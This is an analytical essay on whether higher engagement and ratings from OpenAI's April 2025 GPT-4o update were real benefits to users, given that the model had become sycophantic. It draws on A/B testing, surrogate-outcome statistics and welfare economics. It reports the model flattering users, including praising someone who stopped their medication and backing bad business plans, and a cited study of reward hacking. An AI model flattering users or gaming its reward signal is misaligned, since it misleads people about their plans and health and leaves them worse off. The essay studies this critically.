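# Whether gains in user engagement count as benefits when a chatbot becomes more flattering or less honest

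## The question, and the ChatGPT update that raised it

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The company had first tested the new version on a small share of users, who preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. Three days after the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model praised people and agreed with them almost regardless of what they wrote.

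Anyone deciding on such a release has to weigh the new version's popularity against its flattery, which requires knowing what the popularity is worth. More frequent use and higher ratings are good for the company that sells the product, but one cannot tell from trial figures alone whether this extra use and approval is also good for users.

### How OpenAI makes and checks an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, describes how the company trains its models. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text, train it further on examples of ideal replies, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and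 safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. Much of the finished model's behaviour depends on how heavily the engineers weight each signal.

The candidate model then goes through several checks. In offline evaluations, staff run it on fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation, without live users. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy metric for usefulness, meaning an easily measured substitute for it. Safety evaluations mainly test for harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and a bad result can stop a launch. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to hold back a release. Experienced staff also talk to the model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that don't show up in the scores. The model then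 goes through an A/B test.

An A/B test is a randomised experiment on live users. The company gives the new version to some people, chosen at random, leaves others on the old one, and compares what the two groups do. Suppose 50 of every 100 people on the old version return the next day and 51 of every 100 on the new one, a measured gain of one percentage point. Because users were assigned at random, the groups should be alike in every other respect. As *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains, only the product change or random noise can then account for the gap, and a statistical test checks whether noise could plausibly have produced it.

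A company needs four times as many users to detect an effect half the size, so tests for small effects need very large groups. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020), an overview written partly by staff of Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, reports that a single test at Bing, Google or LinkedIn commonly reaches over a million people. Final results are usually based on one to two weeks of data. Software computes more than a thousand metrics for each test, and among so many it is easy to find one that has improved, so Kohavi and colleagues want companies to judge success by a very small number of them. They favour sessions per user as one of these. To catch slower effects, they add a holdout group of users who stay on the old version for much longer, so the company can see whether the early gain lasts.

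### What the checks found

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives the fullest account of the April update from inside the company. Engineers had built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI confirms the general picture, saying that the offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that the users who tried the model seemed to like it. The size of the gain, the number of people in the test and the test's length remain unpublished.

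Model Behavior, the team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH felt off. The team thought its replies did too much to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language.

The accounts differ on two points. OpenAI lists the hands-on review before the A/B test, while the Times places it afterwards, which would mean the team objected to a version that had already won the test. OpenAI also says that its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat system, to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the people who made the decision knew of a specific problem, not just a general unease.

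OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, although its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and research on related problems was under way. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI says it had to choose between good evaluations and A/B results on one side and the "subjective flags" of expert testers on the other. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later it described the decision as "the wrong call".

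### The withdrawal and OpenAI's diagnosis

In an announcement still on its *Model Release Notes* page, OpenAI promised better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive. Users noticed that the model also flattered them. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post by someone who had proposed a business selling, literally, shit on a stick. The poster said the chatbot called the idea genius and advised putting $30,000 into it. Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a user who had stopped taking their medication and was told, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". It also describes a user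 whom ChatGPT praised for being angry at someone who asked them for directions.

These are users' own reports, and OpenAI declined to comment on the one about medication. People also share screenshots because they are striking, so the examples show what the model could do but not how often it did it. The loudest users don't represent everyone, either. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, other users protested until the company restored it.

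Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG, which dated from late March. The full rollback took about a day. GG was sycophantic too. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these updates included GG, which OpenAI kept for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the comparison group in the A/B test was using GG, as seems likely, then HH drew more visits than a model that already flattered people a good deal.

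The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A weighted sum is the simplest way to picture how that could happen, though OpenAI has not published its formula. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings carry 30 per cent of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.71 to 0.69. If they carry 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery. This can happen without anyone intending it and without any change to the primary signal.

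OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the same fault as relying too much on short-term feedback, and said the replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous". The diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see whether the flattery went away.

A comparable case with published numbers makes the mechanism more credible. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained with the predicted chance that a user would leave a "Love" reaction as a reward signal, at either a moderate or a heavy weight. In an A/B test in which each version answered at least a million prompts, Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent with the moderate weight and by 28 per cent with the heavy one. The more heavily weighted model also began to end conversations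 for no good reason. The researchers class this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers did not want. They judged that the signal mainly affected the model's personality.

### The terms

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in messages, minutes, sessions or days of use. The "usage patterns" in OpenAI's A/B tests are measures of engagement. Retention, a narrower measure, is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a day, a week or a month. The finding that people were more likely to return daily to HH is about retention. A satisfaction rating is a user's own judgment of a reply or a product, given through a thumbs up or down, a survey answer or a choice between two replies. HH did well on satisfaction too, since users preferred its responses.

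Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. One example is the praise for a user's anger at a stranger who wanted directions. As well as flattery, OpenAI's description of the update covers validating doubts, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. An honesty loss means that a model less often says what is true and relevant when the user would rather hear something else. The person who proposed the cereal cafe, for example, deserved to be told that hardly anyone would come, but wasn't. Sycophancy and honesty losses often occur together, but a model can encourage somebody's anger without saying anything false.

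Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. The user who had stopped taking medication may have felt better when the chatbot said it was proud of them, and may have pressed the thumbs-up. But if they needed the medication, the encouragement left them worse off, and their rating would reflect only how the reply made them feel.

Before the launch, OpenAI had figures for usage, return visits and ratings, but for sycophancy it had its staff's impressions. In its account, OpenAI mentions no measurement of how the update affected anyone's welfare.

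### Three possible answers

Assuming the A/B test was sound, HH brought users back more often, and they chose it more often. Was that gain a benefit to them that the flattery outweighed, a smaller benefit than it looked, or no benefit at all?

Those who count the gain in engagement as a full benefit can argue that users chose to return and know their own purposes better than a product team does. They can also point to ordinary practice. Kohavi and colleagues write that when users come more often, "it is usually a strong sign that the treatment is useful". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the withdrawal, disclaims time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company still watches whether people return, because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". In August 2024 the company had released an update because users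 "tend to prefer" it, while admitting that it could not yet specify how the replies differed. On this view, the April 2025 update was a mistake because its harm outweighed a real benefit, and a big enough rise in return visits could have justified the same amount of flattery.

The argument for counting part of the engagement gain as a benefit is that HH combined flattery with other features. One person may have come back because the model remembered the details of a project or solved a chemistry problem, and another because it had called them brilliant. The A/B test gives a single number for both. Even Altman, in his post complaining about the personality, allowed that there were "some very good parts of it". Counting part of the gain seems the natural answer, but it is incomplete without an estimate of how much came from flattery. Nearly all of the gain would still count if flattery produced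 a tenth of it, but very little would if flattery produced nine tenths. OpenAI's published account describes no test of HH with the flattery taken out.

OpenAI's diagnosis supports the view that the gain in engagement was no benefit. If training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings taught the model to flatter, then the ratings and preferences in the A/B test largely measured how well it flattered. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, adds that researchers trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' side-by-side choices, so the company trained and tested the model on the same kind of feedback. Counting the result as a benefit would then mean counting the flattery itself as a benefit. This is a strong argument against relying on the ratings, but it does not establish that the gain was worth nothing. OpenAI notes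 that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so ratings carry some information about quality, and the person with the chemistry problem did get it solved. Someone who holds that the gain was worth nothing has to show that the additional visits brought users nothing of value, or that any pleasure they took in the praise does not count.

The three views disagree about how much of the gain's apparent value is real. Let G be the value the gain would have if every extra visit and preference reflected a real improvement for the user, and let kG be its actual value. The full-benefit view sets k at 1, the partial view sets it between 0 and 1, and the no-benefit view sets it at 0. It could also be negative, if the extra use harmed people. The value of k depends partly on facts, such as whether the gain persists once the flattery is gone and whether people who return more often fare any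 better. It also depends on a question of principle, whether enjoying undeserved praise is good for anyone. The HH episode cannot settle the factual questions, because the update was live for all users for about three days, too short a time to learn whether they would have kept coming back.

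## What usage, return rates and ratings measure

A chatbot company can judge how popular an update is from usage logs, users' ratings of individual replies and choices between them, survey answers and payments. These figures come from different people and cover different periods.

| Metric | What the company records | Who supplies the data | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and minutes | Messages sent and time spent, from server logs | Every user | One conversation, added up by day or month |
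| Daily or weekly return | Whether a user was active again | Every user | A day, a week or a month |
| Thumbs rating | A vote up or down on one reply | The few who press the button | The moment of reading |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two replies to the same prompt the user picks | Users who see a pair and choose | The moment of reading |
| Satisfaction survey | An answer on a scale, about a reply or the whole product | Invited users who respond | Whatever the question covers, from memory |
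| Subscription renewal | Whether the user pays for another term | Paying users | Usually a month or a year |

Usage, return rates and ratings can each rise because the chatbot has become more helpful, or for other reasons that differ by metric.

### Messages and minutes

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

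A user may send more messages because the chatbot solved one problem and they have brought it another, because the first answer was wrong or incomplete, because the reply ended with a question, or because they like being praised. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. They had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. With a tool like this, a rise in messages per conversation could easily mean that more answers were failing. Developers want to finish a task, but someone who talks to a chatbot for company may value a long conversation for its own sake.

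Usage can rise because a product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug caused Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to show very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements, which now looked relatively useful. Both figures contributed to goals that Bing's executives had set, so the company would have kept the bug if it had judged the experiment by these figures.

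To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A search engine that gives worse results can receive more queries in total than a better one. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month, where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. At two queries per session, they make 20,000 queries a month. If bad results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000, although nobody comes back more often. If good results lower queries per session to 1.8 and people return for eleven sessions, the total falls to 19,800.

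Experimenters can't judge an experiment by the number of users, since they decide how many people go into each group. Kohavi and colleagues wanted queries per session to fall, because people who find an answer quickly need fewer searches, provided that users still completed their tasks, since a fall can also mean that people have given up. They wanted sessions per user to rise, reasoning that "satisfied users will come more". They would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to identify a task from the logs. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on controlled experiments, describes the criterion Bing came to use, which weighs revenue against sessions per user and other signs of a good experience.

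A chatbot's messages per conversation resemble Bing's queries per session, and its return visits resemble sessions per user. OpenAI's public position also separates use within a session from return visits. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," OpenAI wrote in August 2025, when it also began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. So hardly anyone defends extra minutes as a benefit in themselves, and ratings and return visits are stronger candidates.

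### Ratings, choices and surveys

A thumbs rating directly records what the person who asked the question thought of the answer, but very few people give one. The Google developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent, and left a rating in only 2 per cent of conversations. Nam and colleagues put this down to people at work lacking the motivation to stop and press a button.

Users who rate chatbot replies aren't typical of all users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) explains that people tend to leave feedback when a reply delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. It cites one chatbot deployment where the raw ratings implied a quality of 34 per cent, but a corrected estimate was 83 per cent. If these figures are shares of good replies, unhappy users were about nine and a half times as likely to leave a rating as happy ones.

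An A/B test removes part of the bias caused by users who don't rate, because the same kinds of people fail to rate in both groups. Some bias remains if the update changes who rates. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 replies are good under both versions. Under the old version, users rate 1 per cent of the good replies and 5 per cent of the bad ones, which gives eight thumbs up and ten thumbs down, or 44 per cent positive. The new version is much more charming, and users now rate 2 per cent of the good replies and still 5 per cent of the bad ones. That gives sixteen thumbs up and ten thumbs down, or 62 per cent positive.

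Side-by-side comparisons, in which users choose between two replies, depend less on who is motivated to complain, although users can still skip the question. The choice shows which reply a user preferred, but not by how much, and the preferred reply may still be a bad answer. Accuracy can determine the choice, but so can length, tone, confidence and flattery.

A more basic limit of thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices is that people make them when they read the reply, before they have acted on it. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. A programmer usually discovers a wrong answer within minutes, when the code fails, but someone who asked whether to leave their job may not find out for years that the advice was bad. Experiments have shown that flattery can raise ratings, but that doesn't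 show how much of a given gain is due to flattery.

A company can survey users about the past month instead of the last reply, so they can take into account how the advice turned out. It also chooses whom to invite, which can make the sample more representative if most of them respond. But people answer from memory and can report only the consequences they have noticed, so someone who never learned that the chatbot had misinformed them would have no reason to rate it lower.

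### Return visits and renewals

By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That October, a memo to staff set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI publicly justifies tracking return rates on the grounds that return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

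Return rates have several advantages over ratings and message counts. They cover all users, including the vast majority who never rate a reply. People also decide whether to return after they have had some time to see whether the last answer worked. A poor answer may force someone to send more messages that day, but it gives them a reason to try another company's chatbot next time. Kohavi and colleagues used the same reasoning when they chose sessions per user over queries.

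Even if usefulness brings people back to a chatbot, a company looking at its return rate has to infer the cause from the effect. People may also return because they open the app every morning out of habit, because they miss the praise, or because yesterday's answer left the job unfinished. Some have no real alternative, for instance when their employer pays for only one chatbot or when the one they use has stored months of their projects in its memory. A very useful answer can even reduce return visits, since someone who learns from the chatbot how to write spreadsheet formulas will ask for fewer of them.

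The time between visits helps users judge a chatbot's advice only if they see the consequences before they return. Someone whose code has crashed knows it by the next day. But someone planning a soggy cereal cafe could return daily for months, perhaps with questions about leases and menus, before discovering that it had no customers. For advice of this kind, users who return each day know hardly more about how the advice turned out than users who give it a thumbs-up.

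Another flaw in the argument is that a product can be worthwhile even if a change to it is not. If an update raises next-day return from 50 to 51 people in every 100, most of the original 50 quite likely find ChatGPT useful, and OpenAI's sentence may be true of them. But they would have come back without the update. The release should be judged by why the one extra person in each hundred came back, and the product's usefulness to everyone else is weak evidence about that.

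Nam and colleagues made a rough check of how closely return follows satisfaction by comparing the average tone of each developer's messages over four weeks with whether that person used the assistant at all in the next four. Developers who had sounded happier were more likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in return. The true link may be stronger, because the automatic classification of tone matched human judgements in only 75 per cent of cases. Still, the measured correlation is far too weak for a company to use return and satisfaction interchangeably.

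Subscription renewals are an imperfect measure of benefit, though they seem like better evidence than usage because they cost money. OpenAI also treats them as evidence, writing that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". But subscriptions commonly renew unless the customer cancels, so some renewals happen because the customer forgot. A subscription also covers the whole product, so someone who dislikes the chatbot's manner may keep paying for the coding tools. Renewals are also too slow for an ordinary A/B test. In two weeks, only about half of monthly subscribers and one in twenty-six annual subscribers reach a renewal date.

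### When a gain in a proxy is a gain in the outcome

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for decades. A trial that waits for deaths takes years, so researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, which changes sooner and which they expect to track the outcome they care about. Doctors once used irregular heartbeats, for example, as a surrogate for death from heart disease. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of dying. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with the outcome but makes the outcome itself worse.

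*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. Let S be the number of days a person returns and Y be that person's welfare. The superscript 1 marks the new version of the chatbot and 0 marks the old one.

- P(Yᵃ > y | Sᵃ = s) increases with s. On either version, people who return more often tend to be better off.
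- P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s. The new version shifts return visits upwards across the whole range.
- P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s. Among people who return equally often, those on the new version are at least as well off as those on the old one.

This is enough because the change from the old version to the new one can be split into two steps. The first step moves people up to the new version's higher return rates, but gives them the welfare that went with those rates on the old version. Average welfare can't fall, since higher rates went with higher welfare. The second step replaces the old welfare levels with the new ones, and by the last condition, welfare can't fall here either.

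An A/B test on return visits can check only the condition about S¹ and S⁰. The other two require data on how people's lives are going. A flattering update is likely to break the last condition if it gives worse advice to people who would have come back just as often anyway. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If one fails, a gain may still be real, but the return rate alone can't establish it.

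*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for cases in which nobody can check the conditions directly. One is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as when flattery encourages a bad decision whether or not the person returns the next day. Another is whether something else might explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together. People with interesting jobs, for instance, may have both more uses for a chatbot and better lives. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in people other than those for whom it matters. Return visits may be good for a student working through a course, while the update mainly brings back people who want to hear that they are right.

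A strong correlation between return visits and welfare would not show that an update that increases return visits also improves welfare. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that an update may lower welfare even if it causes more return visits and return visits cause higher welfare on average. Averages can also hide harm to a minority. An update might help most people a little and seriously harm a few of those who return most. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that bounds the share of individuals whom a treatment could harm while their surrogate improves.

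Technology companies often take a more practical approach and look at a metric's track record. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 A/B tests from an industrial recommendation system. They call a proxy good if its measured effect in an experiment closely follows the true effect on the long-term outcome:

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

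In this formula, r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the outcome. Noise is the random variation in the measured effect on the proxy within one experiment, and signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments. If r is 0.8 and noise equals signal, the quality is 0.57. A much larger test would bring it close to 0.8 but never above, because adding users reduces noise but doesn't change r. Metrics that respond quickly may also be worse proxies. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that the more sensitive a proxy was in the short term, the less well it detected movements in the long-term metric.

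The approach could work for chatbots if a company had measured both return visits and welfare for dozens of past updates. But the long-term outcome in this literature is usually a business metric, such as how often people visit. A proxy that predicts it well has been shown only to predict later usage. Tripuraneni and colleagues also have to assume that the new experiment resembles the old ones, which they admit is a strong assumption. It looks especially doubtful for an update like HH, which was trained on thumbs ratings and so may have been popular for different reasons than earlier updates were.

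### An invented example

Imagine 1,000 users of a chatbot. Half have regular work that it does well, come back every day, and have an average welfare of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. The other half have little use for it, don't come back, and have an average welfare of 5. Retention is 50 per cent, average welfare is 6, and people who return are better off on average than those who don't.

The company releases a more flattering version. One hundred of the occasional users enjoy the praise and start coming back daily, but the extra visits don't benefit them. The advice also becomes slightly worse for everybody, which lowers each person's welfare by half a point.

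| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return | 500 | 600 |
| Average welfare of those who return | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Average welfare of those who don't | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Average welfare of all users | 6.0 | 5.5 |

Retention has risen from 50 to 60 per cent, and welfare has fallen by half a point. Returning users are still better off than the rest, so the correlation between returning and welfare looks as strong as before. An analyst who relied on that correlation would assume that the hundred new returners had each moved from 5 to 7, and would report that average welfare had risen from 6 to 6.2.

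The analyst made two separate mistakes. Having regular work for the chatbot explained both the return visits and the higher welfare, so bringing back people without such work gained them nothing. That alone would have left average welfare at 6. It fell to 5.5 only because the advice got worse, which also affected people whose habits never changed. In the value kG from the HH case, the analyst's G is 0.2 and k is zero, because the extra visits were worth nothing. The half-point loss is a harm of the update and should be weighed against any benefits.

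### What long holdout experiments add

A test of a week or two measures how people respond while a change is new. Once they have adjusted, comparing them with a holdout group, which doesn't get the change, may show the opposite effect. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes five of the company's analysts, describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few, highly relevant notifications. These users visited less at first. The analysts suspected that satisfied users would eventually visit more often, so they ran the experiment for a year. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end these users were using Facebook more than the others.

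The quoted post doesn't give the size of the effect, but it is relevant to both sides of the argument about retention. Over a year, satisfaction and usage rose together, as OpenAI's reasoning would predict. Over the first weeks they moved in opposite directions, and a team that stopped measuring then and judged by usage would have concluded that more interruptions served users better.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found a way to separate lasting changes in people's behaviour from their immediate reaction to Google's search advertising, which simply running a test for longer doesn't do. They showed two groups different ads for about three months and then gave both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned or got used to in the meantime. To follow the change as it happened, they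 also gave the new treatment to a fresh random set of users each day and compared them with people who had received it throughout. They found that people's willingness to click on ads gradually rose or fell with the quality of the ads they had seen, then levelled off. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

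A chatbot company could copy the design by giving one group a flattering model and another a candid one for three months, then moving everybody to the candid model. If the two groups returned at the same rate immediately after the switch, the flattery had drawn people in only while it lasted. If the flattered group kept returning more often, its members had either formed a habit or discovered more uses for the chatbot, and visit counts alone wouldn't show which. Even in a year-long test of return visits, a product that people found hard to stop using would do very well.

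Researchers can learn more by measuring something other than use in the same groups. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used a holdout group that Facebook had kept for years, and studied how advertising affected users' welfare instead of how often they visited. A chatbot company that kept some users on an older model could study welfare in the same way.

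## The case for counting what users choose

Those who count an engagement gain as a full benefit can rest their case on choice: nobody made people come back to the new version. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Users return more often to the new version because they prefer it to the old one.
2. They choose with adequate information and unimpaired judgement.
3. People who get what they prefer under those conditions are better off for it.
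4. So the gain in engagement is a benefit to users.

### Why economists infer welfare from choice

Economists can observe what people choose, but not how satisfied they are. Paul Samuelson, who introduced revealed preference in a 1938 article, wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left that person better off, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*.

Suppose a woman spends $12 a week on coffee at $3 a cup and tea at $1, and buys two coffees and six teas. Coffee then falls to $2 and tea rises to $1.30. Her old basket would now cost $11.80, but she buys four coffees and three teas for $11.90. At the old prices that basket would have cost $15, more than she had. She chose it when she could still afford the old one, so an economist can infer that the price change made her better off by her own ranking, without a theory of what coffee does for her.

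Inferring a user's preferences from her choices assumes that those choices are consistent. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who chooses X from a set of options that includes Y never chooses Y and rejects X when both are available. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, older theories began with a preference, such as a desire for pleasure, and derived choices from it, while revealed preference theory starts with choice and treats preference as a formal description of it, whatever the motive.

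Welfare economics aims to help people move up their own preference rankings, as *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* explains. This approach would appeal to a company with 500 million users because it wouldn't have to decide what is good for each of them.

### What an A/B test lets users choose

The first premise is that users prefer the new version to the old one, but an A/B test on return visits doesn't let them choose between the two. In OpenAI's test of HH, the flattering update, each person had either HH or the version it was meant to replace, and could only open that version or do something else.

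If 51 of every 100 people return to the new version and 50 to the old, on balance about one person in a hundred returns only because of the update. That person prefers the new version to doing something else, and doing something else to the old version, so if their preferences are transitive, they prefer the new version to the old. The same gap could also arise if six people would return only to the new version and five only to the old. People who would return to either version don't show by returning which one they like better. An update that gave all of them slightly better answers would benefit them without changing the return rate, so a small engagement gain can understate a benefit as well as overstate it.

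Side-by-side choices fill some of this gap because users see both options, although they are comparing two replies rather than two products. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources said users preferred HH's responses, so the first premise has fair support as a claim about what people liked at the time.

Some defenders would say the first premise needs no such support. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, the economist Murray Rothbard argued that desire motivates all action, and that we can deduce specific desires only from what people do. On this view, everyone who returned wanted to return, including the person who came back because yesterday's answer had failed. This secures the first premise, but if every return visit shows a preference, the third premise has to cover visits made from habit or necessity too.

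### When the product supplies the information

Someone who buys headphones knows after a week how they sound and can use that knowledge when choosing the next pair. But chatbot users may depend on information from the chatbot itself to judge whether the chatbot is any good.

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a set of options can itself inform the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of a guest who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but who leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest's choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but they are sensible because the offer revealed something about the friend. One reply, recorded in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Preferences*, is that the consistency conditions were meant only for cases where changing the options doesn't change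 what the chooser knows. Chatbot updates are often not such cases, since they change what users hear about their own plans.

An invented example shows how badly users can then choose. Suppose 30 of every 100 business plans that users describe are good. Pursuing a good plan is worth 10 to the user, pursuing a bad one is worth −10, and dropping a plan is worth 0. A candid chatbot praises 90 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad ones. A flattering one praises the same share of good plans but 80 per cent of the bad ones. Users of either chatbot believe it is candid and pursue every plan it praises.

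| | Candid version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans praised, out of 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Bad plans praised, out of 70 | 7 | 56 |
| Chance that a praised plan is good | 79% | 33% |
| Average value per plan that users expect | +2.0 | +4.9 |
| Average value per plan that users get | +2.0 | −2.9 |

Users expect each praised plan to be worth about 5.9, which is correct for the candid version. The flattering version praises 83 plans instead of 34, so its users think they gain more than twice as much from it and have good reason to prefer it. But it leaves them worse off than if they had dropped every plan. Their reasoning is correct, but it starts from a false belief about how often the chatbot praises bad plans.

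Adequate information for choosing between these two versions has to include the chatbot's error rate on the kind of question the user asks. A user who knew this rate would see that praise from the flattering version raises the chance of a good plan only from 30 to 33 per cent, and would ignore the praise. The preference depends on a belief, as in the encyclopedia's example of someone who buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent cavities and may stop if they no longer think it works. By contrast, the second premise may well be true of a user who knows that the praise is empty and enjoys it anyway, though whether such enjoyment is a benefit is a separate question.

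Defenders can point out that in April 2025 many users noticed the flattery within days, without OpenAI telling them. But the user who asked about the soggy cereal cafe already knew it was a bad idea, so they could tell the praise was undeserved. A person with a sincere plan doesn't have that knowledge, and most people don't submit enough business plans to notice that the chatbot approves of nearly all of them.

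Economists have tried to say when a choice is too ill-informed to count. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) describes Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which treats a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. This covers someone who misreads a price tag, but it may not cover someone whose only information about a plan came from the chatbot, because their view of the plan agrees with everything they have been told. Whether it does depends largely on whether "available" information includes what they could have learned by asking an accountant.

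The second premise also requires unimpaired judgement, which people can lack even when they have all the facts, as with a smoker who wants to quit. The user who stopped taking medication may have been unable to judge the chatbot's congratulations.

### Whether getting what one prefers makes one better off

Sen objected to the third premise in 1977, arguing that people's preferences extend well beyond their own welfare. They care about other people, justice and tradition, and they choose accordingly. The encyclopedia concludes that preference can't be closely tied to both choice and welfare.

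Suppose a woman opens a chatbot every evening to sort out her father's insurance claims. If "preference" means whatever explains her choice, she prefers to do this, but it doesn't follow that she is better off, since the benefit may well go to her father. If "preference" means what she thinks is best for herself, getting it is more likely to benefit her, but her return visits no longer show that she has such a preference. The argument needs one meaning that works in both the first and third premises.

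*Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) offers a way to keep part of the argument. False beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them, so Hausman and McPherson deny that welfare is simply getting what one prefers. But they think preferences are reliable evidence of welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, spells out the conditions: people must have true beliefs about their options, be competent to judge what is good for them, and be aiming at their own good when they choose.

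On this account, an engagement gain would be evidence of a benefit, and the better the conditions hold, the stronger that evidence would be. Hausman thinks we can often judge how well they hold from platitudes that nobody disputes, such as that illness makes people worse off. That platitude covers the case of the person who stopped taking medication they needed, but no platitude settles whether a little unearned praise each day is good or bad for somebody.

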